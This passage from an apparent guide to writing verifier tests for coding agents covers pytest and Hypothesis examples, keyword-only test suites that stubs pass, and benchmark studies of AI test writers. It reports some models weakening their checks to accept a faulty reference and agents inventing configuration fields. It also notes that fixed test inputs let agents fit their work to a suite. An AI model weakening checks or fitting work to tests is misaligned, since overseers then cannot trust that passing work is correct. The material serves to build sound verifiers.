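    assert port == 8080

def test_missing_file_error_contains_path(tmp_path):
    """Criterion 3: the error for a missing file contains its path."""
    missing = str(tmp_path / "absent.json")
    with pytest.raises(FileNotFoundError) as caught:
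        load_settings(missing, {}, {"region": "override"})
    assert missing in str(caught.value)

def test_override_does_not_reach_next_call(tmp_path):
    """Criterion 4: a setting from one call is absent from the next."""
    path = write_file(tmp_path, {"region": "file"})
    env = {}
    load_settings(path, env, {"first_call_only": "x"})
    second = load_settings(path, env, {})
    assert "first_call_only" not in second

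def test_edited_result_does_not_reach_next_call(tmp_path):
    """Criterion 4: editing one result does not change the next."""
    path = write_file(tmp_path, {"hosts": ["a"]})
    first = load_settings(path, {}, {})
    first["hosts"].append("b")
    second = load_settings(path, {}, {})
    assert second["hosts"] == ["a"]
```

`tmp_path` is an empty folder that pytest creates for each test, so no test can find a file that another one left behind. The `parametrize` line runs one function three times, once for each source of the port.

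The test with `False` catches candidates that look up a setting with an expression like `overrides.get(name) or env.get(name)`. Such a candidate passes the first two tests but fails this one, because Python's `or` skips `False` as though the override were missing. In the port test, `port == 8080` rejects the string "8080" but accepts the float 8080.0, which Python treats as equal to 8080. The test includes the `isinstance` line to reject the float.

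The missing-file test supplies an override because a plausible candidate might report an error only when it has no settings at all. The test checks that the error message contains the path, as the criterion requires, and allows any wording around it. The earlier `to_seconds` test required the words "empty input" and rejected two correct programs.

Criterion 4 is the easiest to test badly. A faulty candidate might keep a single dictionary for the whole program and update it on every call, first from the file, then from `env` and then from `overrides`. To catch this, a test needs a setting that only the first call supplies, such as `first_call_only`. The obvious test, which overrides `region` in the first call and checks that the second returns the file's region, misses the fault because reading the file again restores the old value. The `first_call_only` test also passes the same `env` dictionary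 to both calls, which exposes a candidate that copies the overrides into it. The last test catches a candidate that caches the parsed file and returns the same list twice.

None of the tests compares the whole result with an expected dictionary, because that shorter and seemingly stricter check would reject a candidate that sensibly adds a default timeout.

One entry in the plan's last column should go back to the author. If `overrides` contains a list, the result may contain the same list, not a copy. A caller who edits that list in the result then changes `overrides` too, and a second call with the same `overrides` returns the edited list. Criterion 4 arguably forbids this, but its author may not have meant to require copying.

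pytest counts nine tests in this file, one fewer than Han and colleagues' minimum. A model could reach ten by repeating the first test with `timeout` in place of `region`, which would satisfy the rule and catch almost nothing new.

### Parsing files instead of searching their text

Many tasks end in a configuration file and not in a function. Suppose a criterion requires that the service `api` in `services.json` use port 8000. A test could search the file's text for `"port": 8000`. That would accept this file, in which the wrong service has the port:

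```json
{"api": {"port": 9000}, "admin": {"port": 8000}}
```

It would also reject a correct file without a space after the colon. Parsing the file avoids both errors:

```python
def test_api_uses_port_8000():
    """The api service uses port 8000."""
    with open("services.json") as file:
        services = json.load(file)
    assert services["api"]["port"] == 8000
```

The test now depends on the names `api` and `port` and on how they nest, so the task has to state them. It no longer depends on spacing or on the order of the entries.

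Parsing doesn't show that a file will work. In the first version of SWE-Skills-Bench, one task was to configure Linkerd, a tool that manages traffic between services, for a service that uses the gRPC protocol. Han and colleagues report that after the agent read a skill with a similar template, it copied the template's protocol, HTTP/1, and added a field that exists in no version of Linkerd's format. The file would still parse. A test could catch the wrong protocol by comparing the parsed value with `gRPC`, but to catch the invented field it would need Linkerd's own description of the format, or Linkerd itself. If the tool that uses a file is available in the test environment, the best test is usually to run the tool on the file and check the result.

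### Stating a rule once and generating the inputs

Each test so far pairs hand-picked inputs with an expected result. A property-based test instead states a rule that must hold for every valid input, and a library generates inputs in search of one that breaks it. In Naziri and colleagues' notation, f is the program, X its possible inputs, pre(x) the condition that makes an input valid, and P the property. The test tries to establish that

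∀x ∈ X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

The test can only sample X, so a pass means the search found no counterexample. When the test fails, the library shrinks the input by looking for a simpler one that still fails.

The usual library in Python is Hypothesis, which works with pytest. The first criterion of `load_settings` suits it well, because the rule is the same for every setting:

```python
from hypothesis import example, given, settings, strategies as st

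names = st.sampled_from(["region", "name", "debug"])
json_values = st.one_of(st.text(), st.integers(), st.booleans())
any_source = st.dictionaries(names, json_values)
env_source = st.dictionaries(names, st.text(min_size=1))

@settings(max_examples=200, derandomize=True, deadline=None)
@given(file=any_source, env=env_source, overrides=any_source)
@example(file={"debug": True}, env={}, overrides={"debug": False})
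def test_highest_source_wins(tmp_path_factory, file, env, overrides):
    """Criterion 1: each setting comes from the highest source with it."""
    path = write_file(tmp_path_factory.mktemp("case"), file)
    result = load_settings(path, dict(env), dict(overrides))
    for name, value in {**file, **env, **overrides}.items():
        assert result[name] == value
```

The first four definitions after the import are strategies, Hypothesis's name for input generators. `@given` connects them to the test, which then runs on up to 200 combinations of file, environment and overrides. The expression `{**file, **env, **overrides}` merges the three dictionaries so that later values override earlier ones, as criterion 1 requires. The loop checks only settings that some source supplied, so a candidate may still add defaults. This tenth test covers far more combinations than another hand-picked example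 would.

All three sources draw from the same three setting names, so they often contain the same setting. If the names were arbitrary text, two sources would rarely share one, and the test would rarely check which source wins. `port` is not among the names because arbitrary text values would include ports like "eight", for which the criteria don't specify a result.

`min_size=1` keeps empty strings out of `env`. Under a literal reading of criterion 1, an empty value is "there" and overrides the file, but many programs treat an empty environment variable as unset. Hypothesis readily generates empty strings, so without this limit the test would reject those programs. The author should decide which behavior is correct and state it in the criterion, and the test can then include empty strings.

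*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) gives useful rules for choosing what to test. It describes an agent that searches Python packages for bugs. The agent is instructed to test only inputs that the code is meant to handle, and to treat a failure as a false alarm if the test checks a mathematical property that the agent assumed but the code was never claimed to have. For a verifier, the acceptance criteria take the place of claims about the code.

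A property can also be too weak. Naziri and colleagues give the example of a sorting function whose test checks only that the output is in order. A function that drops some elements and sorts the rest would pass, so the test must also check that the output contains the same elements as the input. Similarly, a version of `load_settings` that always returns an empty dictionary would satisfy the property "every value in the result comes from one of the sources".

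Some expected results take more than one line to state. In one of Naziri and colleagues' tests of cronie, a program that runs jobs at set times, the agent wrote a 92-line Python model of the documented time format and compared cronie's schedule with it. The test found a real discrepancy, in which a line that should run a job every second day of the week, starting on Sunday, also ran it at midnight on Monday. But a model that long can have faults of its own, and then the test may reject correct work. Other tests avoid predicting the output. They compare two implementations, or two runs whose results must have a known relation. For instance, a language model's reply has no single correct wording, but it should be the same whether or not the server sends it piece by piece. Of the tests in the study, 41% used comparisons of this kind.

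#### Keeping the verdict stable

By default, Hypothesis chooses new random inputs on each run, so the same candidate could pass one run and fail the next. The `derandomize` setting makes Hypothesis deterministic. It also turns off the database from which Hypothesis replays old failures, so one candidate's failures cannot influence the next candidate's test. Fixing the version of Hypothesis is also sensible, since another version may choose different inputs. `deadline=None` removes the time limit for each input, so a slow machine doesn't cause a failure.

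The `@example` line makes the test always run one specific input, here the override of `False`. According to Hypothesis' *API Reference*, if the test fails on such an input, it stops and reports the failure without generating any other inputs.

*Hypothesis-awkward* (2026) points out that nobody can fit an implementation to inputs that don't exist until the test runs. Fixing the inputs with `derandomize` removes some of that protection, which matters if agents can see the suite or receive its results many times, as they do in training. One compromise is to draw a random seed after the agents have finished and use the same seed for all of them.

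#### How well models write property-based tests

*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries and had agents write tests from the documentation. The researchers chose bugs that generic random inputs almost never trigger. A bug counted as found if at least one test failed on the library with the bug and passed without it. With a prompt that required Hypothesis, eight models found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.8, which the researchers added later, found 81.2%. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

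The researchers also tried an open-ended prompt that only asked for a test that fails because of a bug. With this prompt, Opus 4.8 found just 39.3% of the bugs. It typically wrote two test functions and stopped after exposing one bug. A shorter version of the Hypothesis prompt worked as well for Opus 4.8 as the full one. The shorter version kept the instruction to cover the specification but dropped the list of useful kinds of property. This result indirectly supports Han and colleagues' rule about covering every criterion, although the experiment can't separate the effect of that instruction from the effect of using Hypothesis. Grok 4.1 Fast did worse with the Hypothesis prompt, finding 8 percentage points fewer bugs than with the open-ended one.

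The two prompts led to different mistakes. Jing and colleagues examined a sample of the failures. With the open-ended prompt, where agents wrote ordinary tests, 59% came from wrong expected values and 32% from using a few hand-picked inputs that missed the bug. With the Hypothesis prompt, most failures occurred because the tests didn't generate an input that triggered the bug. In 31%, the agent had misused `assume`, which discards generated inputs. For example, one bug appeared only when two values were equal, but the test began with `assume(val1 != val2)`. In another 31%, the range of inputs was wrong. One agent drew expiry times for a cache from all integers, so the test had almost no chance of hitting the boundary second where the bug appeared.

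`assume` can hide another kind of fault in a verifier. Naziri and colleagues show a database test that discards every query the server rejects, and they note that it cannot detect a server that wrongly rejects a valid query. If `test_highest_source_wins` discarded every input that made `load_settings` raise an error, a candidate that crashed on some valid settings could pass. It is safer to generate only valid inputs and let any error fail the test.

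Using ordinary and property-based tests together finds more bugs. With the Hypothesis prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the eight models, found 86.8% of the bugs in at least two of three runs. Adding the tests it wrote under the open-ended prompt raised this to 95.1%. Bugs that involved several calls or functions were the hardest to find. The eight models found an average of 51% of these, compared with 66% of bugs that depended on a single condition. Criterion 4 of `load_settings` belongs to the harder group, which is a good reason to write its tests by hand or at least read them closely.

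Like a mutation score, these figures give little information about false rejections. Zhong and colleagues point out that a test in *PBT-Bench* has to accept only one implementation, the corrected library.

Naziri and colleagues' results are more worrying. They had two tools write property-based tests with Claude Opus 5 for ten widely used programs, including PostgreSQL and PyTorch, and examined 30 failures from each tool. Only 9 failures from one and 4 from the other revealed real faults, and most of the rest came from wrong expectations in the tests. The better tool had already run its tests and revised those it judged to be false alarms. False alarms will make up a smaller share of failures in an agent's new code, because mature programs have few faults left to find, but every false alarm in a verifier still means a false rejection.

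## Choosing what the test writer sees

A model that writes tests from acceptance criteria alone has to guess whatever the criteria leave out. Showing it more, such as the existing code or a finished solution, removes some of the guesswork, but its tests may then demand details that no criterion requires. Each row after the first lists something the test writer could see in addition to the specification:

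| Material | What it adds | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Specification only | No program can bias the tests | The writer guesses names, formats and missing results |
| Repository before the change | Real import paths, function names and conventions | The tests preserve behaviour that the task is supposed to change |
| Source code of a reference implementation | A way to check every expected result | The tests reject correct programs that work differently |
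| A reference program to run but not read | The right output for any input | The tests demand incidental details of that output |
| The candidate | Hints about where this program might fail | The tests accept the candidate's mistakes |

For most tasks in an existing project, the test writer needs to see at least the repository. The SWE-bench instructions in *Veritas* show one way to limit what it sees. The model gets the bug report and the code as it was before the fix, without the version history, and never sees the developers' fix or their tests. It must confirm in the source that every function its tests call exists.

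### Tests that copy a reference implementation

SpecGuardBench measures how closely agents' tests follow a specification when the agents can also see a reference implementation. Zhong and colleagues made a task from each of 291 requirements across 13 Python repositories, giving the agent the requirement, the repository and a reference implementation. The agent is instructed to treat the specification as the standard and isn't told whether the reference meets the requirement.

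The agent writes two functions. `build_cases()` supplies arguments for calls to the code, and `check_case(case)` makes one call and checks the result. The check has to work for any valid arguments, including ones the agent never thought of, so it can't be a list of expected outputs. For example, a function in the astronomy library astropy is required to raise a `TypeError` for any value other than `None`, text or a `Cosmology` object. An agent running GPT-5.6-sol wrote a check that first works out from the argument whether the call should raise an error. If so, only a `TypeError` passes. Otherwise, the check makes the call and asserts nothing, because the requirement doesn't cover those values.

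The benchmark also needs implementations that break the requirement. Claude Opus 5 wrote each of these by adding one fault to the reference. The researchers kept a faulty version only if it passed the project's existing tests, behaved differently from the reference on inputs that Claude had to supply, and was judged by GPT-5.6-sol to violate the requirement in at least two of three votes.

The researchers reused the faulty programs as valid alternatives. A program that breaks only requirement A still meets requirement B, so a good test of B must accept it. For each requirement, they chose at least one such program whose fault lies in overlapping code. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 tasks by hand and confirmed 98% of these classifications. But the alternatives differ only slightly from one reference program. A program that another agent writes from scratch will differ in many more ways,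 so the benchmark probably understates how often these tests would reject correct work.

Zhong and colleagues report three rates. Detection is the share of tasks in which the checks reject the faulty implementation. The false alarm rate is the share in which they reject the reference implementation or a valid alternative. Faithfulness is the share in which they reject the faulty implementation and accept both the reference and the valid alternatives.

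| Agent | Detection | False alarms | Faithfulness | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6-sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% | $0.74 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% | $1.79 |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% | $0.43 |
| OpenCode with GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% | $1.48 |

GPT-5.6-sol catches more faults than GLM-5.3 but also raises more false alarms. The two are about equally faithful, but a benchmark that counted only caught faults would put GPT-5.6-sol well ahead. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

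To find out why agents missed faults, SpecGuardBench replaced their test inputs with ones known to expose the fault and kept their checks unchanged. About three quarters of the faults that Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had missed still went undetected, as did about half for GLM-5.3 and a third for GPT-5.6-sol. In those cases, the checks were too weak. Egashira and colleagues instead attributed missed faults to missing input combinations, but their agents had to cover a whole application, while an agent in SpecGuardBench focuses on one requirement.

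### When the reference is wrong

In the main experiment, the reference was always correct. On 100 of the tasks, Zhong and colleagues repeated the experiment with the faulty implementation as the reference. The agents now had in front of them the very fault that their tests were supposed to catch. The figures give the result with a correct reference first, then with the faulty one:

| Agent | Detection | Rejects the correct implementation | Faithfulness |
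|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 83% → 78% | 4% → 29% | 65% → 46% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66% → 33% | 4% → 31% | 52% → 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70% → 67% | 15% → 41% | 52% → 28% |
| GLM-5.3 | 75% → 44% | 0% → 12% | 68% → 39% |

Every agent lost between 19 and 31 points of faithfulness, and none detected the fault more often for having seen it.

The agents ran their checks on the reference while they worked. Sometimes a check rejected the reference, which meant that one of the two was faulty. Each agent nearly always blamed the same one, and Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 blamed the check. Their final checks often accepted the faulty program, and detection fell by half for Opus 5 and by 31 points for GLM-5.3. Opus 5 in particular wrote checks that accepted the faulty program and rejected the correct one, although it had been told to follow the specification.

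GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro blamed the implementation when a check failed. They still caught nearly as many faults, but they also kept checks that were wrong. Any check that rejects a correct reference must be wrong, so running the checks against one exposes many mistakes. A faulty reference removes that safeguard, and these two agents' checks rejected the correct implementation on 29% and 41% of tasks.

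When nobody knows whether the reference is right, it is safer to tell the test writer to report each disagreement with it, quote the sentence from the specification that supports the test, and let a person decide. If the specification has no such sentence, the test should be removed.

### Running the reference without reading it

A test writer could also run the reference program without seeing its code. When Egashira and colleagues allowed this, GPT-5.6 Sol's mutation score rose only slightly, from 37.7% to 38.1%. Its validity rate, the share of tests with correct expectations, rose from 94.4% to 98.4%.

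The higher validity rate is weaker evidence of good tests than it appears, because a test that copies an accidental detail of the reference implementation's output also counts as valid, and the benchmark has no alternative implementations that would expose such a test. For a verifier, it is safer to write the expected results from the specification first, then run the reference implementation to find disagreements.

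An agent that isn't given a reference program can write its own. The researchers found signs in the agents' logs that Claude Opus 5 had done so in 149 of the 165 tasks, without being told to. It had also made mutants in 33 tasks. Opus 5 had the highest mutation score, although this doesn't show that the extra programs were the reason. Running the tests against a self-written reference can reveal a test that crashes or contradicts another test, but it won't reveal a misunderstanding of the specification, because the same agent wrote both the program and the tests.

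### Telling the test writer what the verifier will observe

Test writers also need to know what will be available when the tests run. *Veritas* gives a coding agent extra instructions for writing verifiers, starting with an evidence header that lists what the verifier will receive. On SWE-bench Verified, this is the patched repository, and on Terminal-Bench, it is the files the candidate's agent left behind. The test writer must check only what this evidence can show, and must skip a requirement that leaves no trace in it rather than make up a substitute.

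The header also gives the final state priority over what an agent said. In a simulated banking task, the agent had to verify a customer's identity. In one run, the customer typed a date of birth, but the database held no record of the verification. A verifier written by an ordinary coding agent accepted the run, while the verifier written with the evidence header rejected it because the record was missing.

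Nine authoring principles follow the header. They require the model to test outcomes rather than implementation details, and to fail a candidate that does nothing or only claims success. Each assertion should use the weakest comparison that still separates correct solutions from wrong ones, for example by checking an error's type instead of its exact message. Before writing an assertion, the model should check whether a correct solution in a different form would pass. The last principle requires a check that the verifier file exists and loads.

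One scientific task shows what the principles can achieve without a reference. The candidate had to write a function that locates damage on a plate from ultrasonic signals. The environment came with a placeholder that always returned the centre of the plate. An ordinary agent's verifier checked only that each answer was a point on the plate, so the placeholder passed. The *Veritas* verifier altered signals from a healthy plate to imitate damage at three chosen points. It required an answer within 3 cm of each, and the placeholder failed on the first.

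*Veritas* also includes a library of 19,603 rules for fields such as law and finance. The library applies only when the verifier can read the agent's conversation, so it was not used on SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench.

#### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

*Veritas* compares the generated verifiers' verdicts with those of the benchmarks' own tests, using Cohen's kappa (κ). Two verifiers that both pass most candidates will often agree by luck, and κ corrects for this:

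κ = (a − c) / (1 − c), where c = v × r + (1 − v) × (1 − r)

Here a is the share of candidates on which the two verdicts agree, and c is the share expected by chance. The verifier passes a share v of the candidates, and the official tests pass a share r. The score is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level, and negative for anything worse.

The earlier two-test suite for `to_seconds` passed five of the ten candidates. Six of the ten were actually correct, and seven of the suite's verdicts were right, so c = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5 and κ = (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.4. A suite that failed every candidate would give four right verdicts, but c would also be 0.4, so κ would be 0.

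The published scores use a stricter version, κ\*, which counts every missing verdict as wrong. If the `to_seconds` suite crashed on two of the correct candidates that it now passes, its κ\* would fall from 0.4 to 0.07.

#### Results against seven ordinary harnesses

The comparison ran *Veritas* and seven ordinary harnesses with the same model, GLM-5.2. The ordinary harnesses received only a description of the file to write and how it would run. The SWE-bench Verified results cover 435 candidates on 138 tasks, and the Terminal-Bench results cover 189 candidates on 33 tasks.

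| Harness | κ\* on SWE-bench Verified | κ\* on Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| *Veritas* | 0.720 | 0.465 |
| pi | 0.693 | 0.048 |
| OpenCode | 0.678 | 0.336 |
| Codex CLI | 0.599 | 0.387 |
| Claude Code | 0.557 | 0.238 |
| Terminus 2 | 0.518 | −0.043 |
| Hermes | 0.503 | 0.087 |
| Gemini CLI | 0.396 | 0.022 |

*Veritas* has only a small lead over pi on SWE-bench Verified. Another *Veritas* run there scored 0.741, so the lead is about as large as the difference between its own two runs. The researchers also developed the instructions on these SWE-bench tasks and added Terminal-Bench only after the instructions were final, so Terminal-Bench is the fairer test. With GPT-5.6-sol, plain Codex CLI scored slightly higher than *Veritas* on both benchmarks.

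Many low scores come from missing verdicts. On Terminal-Bench, the verdicts pi gave agreed with the official ones better than any other harness's (κ of 0.671), but pi gave none for 67 of the 189 candidates, while *Veritas* missed only 7. The evidence header seems to help by reducing missing verdicts. Without it, missing verdicts on SWE-bench Verified rose from 15 to 46 and κ\* fell from 0.741 to 0.579, while agreement on the remaining candidates hardly changed.

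The verifiers that did run were mostly too strict. On Terminal-Bench, the *Veritas* verifiers rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing, but they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Giving the model more information can make its verifiers even stricter. On a set of customer-service tasks, *Veritas* without its authoring principles scored 0.250, compared with 0.563 for OpenCode, the harness it extends. The extra material led the model to add checks that correct runs failed.

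A test writer can also cause false rejections by guessing the answer. One Terminal-Bench task asks for positions in protein sequences that share an unnamed feature. Qwen Code, running Qwen3.7-Plus, inferred a rule from the training examples and wrote a verifier that required an exact match with it. The rule was wrong, so the verifier rejected the correct answer. With the *Veritas* instructions, the same model considered solving the task but decided against it. Its verifier checked only the format and the type of amino acid at each position. This verifier accepted the correct answer, but it would also accept a wrong answer that passed those two checks.

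Most of the candidates in this study were also easy to classify. The SWE-bench Verified candidates were the developers' fix, an empty patch, and the fix missing one of its added lines. Real agents' mistakes are less obvious, so agreement on their patches could be lower.

### Keeping the candidate out of sight

Coding agents usually write some tests for their own work, but Cuadron and Gupta's *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives a reason not to reuse them as the suite. In the study, ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5, worked through chains of 20 requests on real Python projects. The agents submitted work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance that it contained a mistake. Reading the code was no substitute for good tests, since models that reviewed finished implementations were right only 53% of the time.

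Using a separate model to write the tests may not help if that model can see the candidate's code. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty solutions that models had written to short Python tasks and kept those whose faults were hard to expose. Five models then wrote tests from the task description, the faulty code, or both. A fault counted as detected only if a test failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference solution.

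Adding the faulty code to the description lowered detection by an average of 13.2 percentage points. Removing the description as well lowered it by only another 1.9 points, so the models seem to have relied mostly on the code when it was in the prompt. In another experiment, each model wrote its tests in a conversation where the faulty code had appeared as its own answer. Detection was about 14%, compared with 25% when the models wrote tests from the description in a new conversation.

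Prompts that asked the models to reason step by step or to review their tests did not remove the effect. The number of tests and the amount of code they ran did not explain it either. Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that the assertions are the cause, because a test can call the function with the right input and then assert the wrong output that the function produces. Even a deliberately vague task description worked better on its own than the full description with the code. The models were small or old by late 2026 standards, and the tasks were short, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current agents.

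Seeing the code is not always harmful. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small web services from specifications and test its own work. Copies of the same model then wrote tests in fresh conversations. The researchers measured how many of 46 planted faults each set of tests caught:

| Who wrote the tests | What they saw | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|
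| The builder | Specification, a few supplied tests and its own program | 85.1% |
| A fresh copy | Specification | 90.6% |
| A fresh copy | Specification and program | 93.7% |
| A fresh copy | Specification first, then the program | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Specification first, then the program | 85.1% |

Seeing the program helped here, but every program that Sonnet 5.5 built was correct, so the fresh copies were in effect looking at a good reference. Konstantinou and colleagues showed their models only faulty programs. People use a verifier because they don't yet know whether a program is correct.

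If the test writer does use the program, Sion and April's procedure limits the damage. The test writer first writes tests from the specification, and the researchers freeze them before letting it read the program and add more. It therefore cannot weaken an earlier test to suit the code. When several agents attempt the same task, even the added tests are a problem, because they target one agent's program and don't test the others in the same way.

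In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026), a model writes one functional test and one security test before any code exists. A script checks that both tests are usable and freezes them. A second instance of the model then writes the code without seeing the tests. If a test fails, the coder gets the error report and tries again. The new version replaces the old one only if it passes a test that the old one failed and fails none that the old one passed. The error reports reveal something about the tests, so a suite that judges the final work should not be used in such a loop.

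### Using the same model for code and tests

A coder and a test writer can misread a criterion in the same way even if they work in separate conversations. For example, "retry up to three times" allows four attempts, but a coder might read it as three attempts in total. If the test writer makes the same mistake, the test will check for three attempts and the faulty program will pass.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes the general problem as correlated errors. If a coder and a tester each misread 10% of criteria independently, they both misread the same criterion only 1% of the time. If the tester repeats all of the coder's misreadings, they both misread the same 10% of criteria, and the tests catch none of those errors. The paper argues that two models from one family cannot count as independent because they share training data and methods.

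The measurements are less clear than the argument. *Coding Triangle* (2025) found that models' solutions scored up to 40% higher on tests written by the same model than on the official tests. Part of that gap arose because the models chose easy inputs, and their tests still caught some of their own errors.

*Accepted but Wrong* (2026) compares the two arrangements on code repairs needed after a library changes. On average, a model's tests accepted 16.1% of its own wrong repairs and 18.7% of other models' wrong repairs. The first figure should have been higher if models were especially bad at catching their own mistakes. The paper concludes that the test writer's ability matters more than its independence, but it also reports that a model that misreads a release note tends to write tests that agree with the misreading.

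Sion and April's results support the same conclusion. GPT-5.5 caught fewer faults than the fresh copy of Sonnet 5.5, perhaps because it was a weaker tester. Their study could not measure shared misreadings because the builder never misread anything, but the builder did leave some behaviour untested. In one specification, the key that prevents double payments was tied to the user, and the builder implemented this correctly. When the researchers planted faults that tied this key, or a similar one for page lists, to the login session instead, the builder's tests missed them every time. The fresh copy that started from the specification caught them in 6 of 10 cases.

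Only 1.9% of the tests written from the specification alone were wrong, but one wrong test is enough to fail a candidate. By the researchers' corrected count, these suites would have blocked a correct program in 6 of 15 runs.

*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that test suites built mainly from LLM output missed faults in human-written programs far more often than faults in LLM-written ones. This weakness is serious when a suite judges human programmers' work, but less so when all the candidates come from coding agents.

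A team choosing a test writer should start with the strongest model it can afford, in a fresh conversation and without showing it the candidate solution. Adding suites from other models catches modestly more bugs, but each suite also brings its own wrong tests. When Egashira and colleagues combined the suites of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share of mutants caught rose from 54% for Opus 5 alone to 59%.

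## Tests that look for words instead of behaviour

Even a strong test writer with a clear specification can produce a test that passes because some text is present, whatever the program does. Such keyword-level tests come in four kinds:

| What the test inspects | Example | A wrong candidate that passes | A correct candidate that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in source code | `assert "FileNotFoundError" in source` | Names the error only in a comment | Lets Python's `open` raise the error |
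| Existence of a file | `assert Path("report.csv").exists()` | Creates an empty file | Writes the report elsewhere, if the task names no path |
| A pattern in unparsed configuration | `assert "replicas: 3" in text` | Contains that line, but commented out | Puts the key in quotation marks |
| Words or length of output | `assert "total" in output` | Prints the wrong total | Prints "Sum: 42", if the task sets no label |

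Tests that only check source code, file existence or unparsed configuration never run the candidate, so a reader can usually spot them quickly. A test that searches the output is easier to miss because it runs the program with real arguments, as a behavioural test does. Its flaw is in the last line, where the assertion accepts almost any output.

### Running the program and checking almost nothing

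Egashira and colleagues describe a clear case from a command-line application that can print completion scripts, which let a shell finish a half-typed command when the user presses Tab. Each shell needs a script in its own language. One of the researchers' mutants printed the Zsh script when the user requested the Elvish one.

The suite that Claude Opus 5 wrote did request the Elvish script, so it ran the faulty code. But it checked only that the script was long and mentioned commands. In outline, a test like that reads:

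```python
def test_elvish_completions():
    """The application prints a completion script for Elvish."""
    script = completions("elvish")
    assert len(script) > 500
    assert "run" in script
```

Here `completions` is a helper that runs the application and returns what it prints. The Zsh script is also long and mentions commands, so the mutant passed. GPT-5.6 Sol's suite missed the mutant too, because it never checked a generated Elvish script.

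The researchers discuss three other mutants that one or both suites missed because the tests lacked the right input. For example, one mutant ignored `await` expressions in JavaScript code when the user gave no path to search, and neither suite tried that combination. More inputs would catch such faults, but they would not have helped Opus 5's suite catch the Elvish fault, because that suite's test already had the right input.

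A stronger test doesn't have to predict the whole script. The best check is to load the script in Elvish. If the test environment has no Elvish, comparing the scripts for different shells is enough to expose this mutant:

```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("other", ["bash", "fish", "zsh"])
def test_elvish_gets_its_own_script(other):
    """The Elvish script is not another shell's script."""
    assert completions("elvish") != completions(other)
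```

This test would still accept an Elvish script full of errors. A third option is to search for `edit:completion:arg-completer`, the variable Elvish uses to find completions. A working Elvish script has to set it, and a Zsh script would not normally mention it. This is still a text check, but it looks for a name that Elvish requires, whereas completion scripts for any shell are long and mention the application's commands.

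### A keyword suite for `load_settings`

The function `load_settings(path, env, overrides)` from the earlier example has four criteria, on precedence, text ports, missing files and shared state. A keyword suite can appear to cover all of them:

```python
from pathlib import Path

def source():
    return Path("config.py").read_text()

def test_module_exists():
    """The agent created config.py."""
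    assert Path("config.py").exists()

def test_uses_all_sources():
    """Criterion 1: overrides, env and the file all count."""
    for word in ["overrides", "env", "json"]:
        assert word in source()

def test_converts_port():
    """Criterion 2: a text port becomes an integer."""
    assert "int(" in source()

def test_reports_missing_file():
    """Criterion 3: a missing file raises FileNotFoundError."""
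    assert "FileNotFoundError" in source()

def test_shares_no_state():
    """Criterion 4: two calls share no state."""
    assert "global" not in source()
```

The assertions are much weaker than the docstrings suggest. A report that lists only test names and docstrings would still look complete, because each criterion has a test and each test has a docstring. The port test looks for the text `int(`, which also occurs in `print(`, so a candidate with one leftover debugging line passes. The last test checks that the word `global` is absent. Python lets a function update a dictionary shared by the whole program without that keyword, so a candidate can share state and still pass. A correct candidate fails if it contains the comment "uses no global state".

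Now take a correct candidate:

```python
import json
import os

def load_settings(path, env, overrides):
    if not os.path.exists(path):
        raise FileNotFoundError(f"No settings file at {path}")
    with open(path) as file:
        result = json.load(file)
    result.update(env)
    result.update(overrides)
    if isinstance(result.get("port"), str):
        result["port"] = int(result["port"])
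    return result
```

A second candidate leaves out the check at the top of the function. It is also correct, because `open` raises a `FileNotFoundError` by itself, and on Linux the message contains the path. A third candidate merges the sources in the opposite order, so the file beats `env` and `env` beats `overrides`. The fourth is a stub:

```python
# Merge overrides, env and the json file. Convert the port with int().
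# Raise FileNotFoundError if the file is missing.
def load_settings(path, env, overrides):
    return {}
```

The table compares the keyword suite with the nine behavioural tests from the earlier example:

| Candidate | Meets every criterion? | Keyword suite | Behavioural suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, names the exception | Yes | Passes (5 of 5) | Passes (9 of 9) |
| Correct, never names the exception | Yes | **Fails** (4 of 5) | Passes (9 of 9) |
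| Precedence reversed | No | **Passes** (5 of 5) | Fails (6 of 9) |
| Stub with the right words in comments | No | **Passes** (5 of 5) | Fails (1 of 9) |

Three of the keyword suite's four verdicts are wrong (marked in bold). Its true positive rate is 50% and its true negative rate is 0%, so its combined score, as Yin and colleagues calculate it, is −50. A suite that passed every program would score 0. Scoring by pass ratio is worse, because the stub gets 100% and a correct program gets 80%.

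The stub passes one behavioural test, `test_override_does_not_reach_next_call`, which checks that a setting is absent from the second result. A program that returns nothing passes any test for absence, so such tests are useful only alongside others that require something to be present.

Running the function doesn't fix the keyword suite by itself. Suppose the model adds this sixth test:

```python
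from config import load_settings

def test_returns_region(tmp_path):
    """Criterion 1: the result contains the region."""
    path = tmp_path / "settings.json"
    path.write_text('{"region": "file"}')
    result = load_settings(str(path), {}, {"region": "override"})
    assert len(result) >= 1
    assert "region" in str(result)
```

The suite now rejects the stub, whose result is empty. It still accepts the candidate with reversed precedence, which returns `{"region": "file"}`, because the word is there even though the value is wrong. Code coverage, a common measure of how much of a program the tests run, would also be misleading, because this one test runs every line of the first correct candidate except the one that raises the error and the one that converts the port.

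### Scripts that search for the fix

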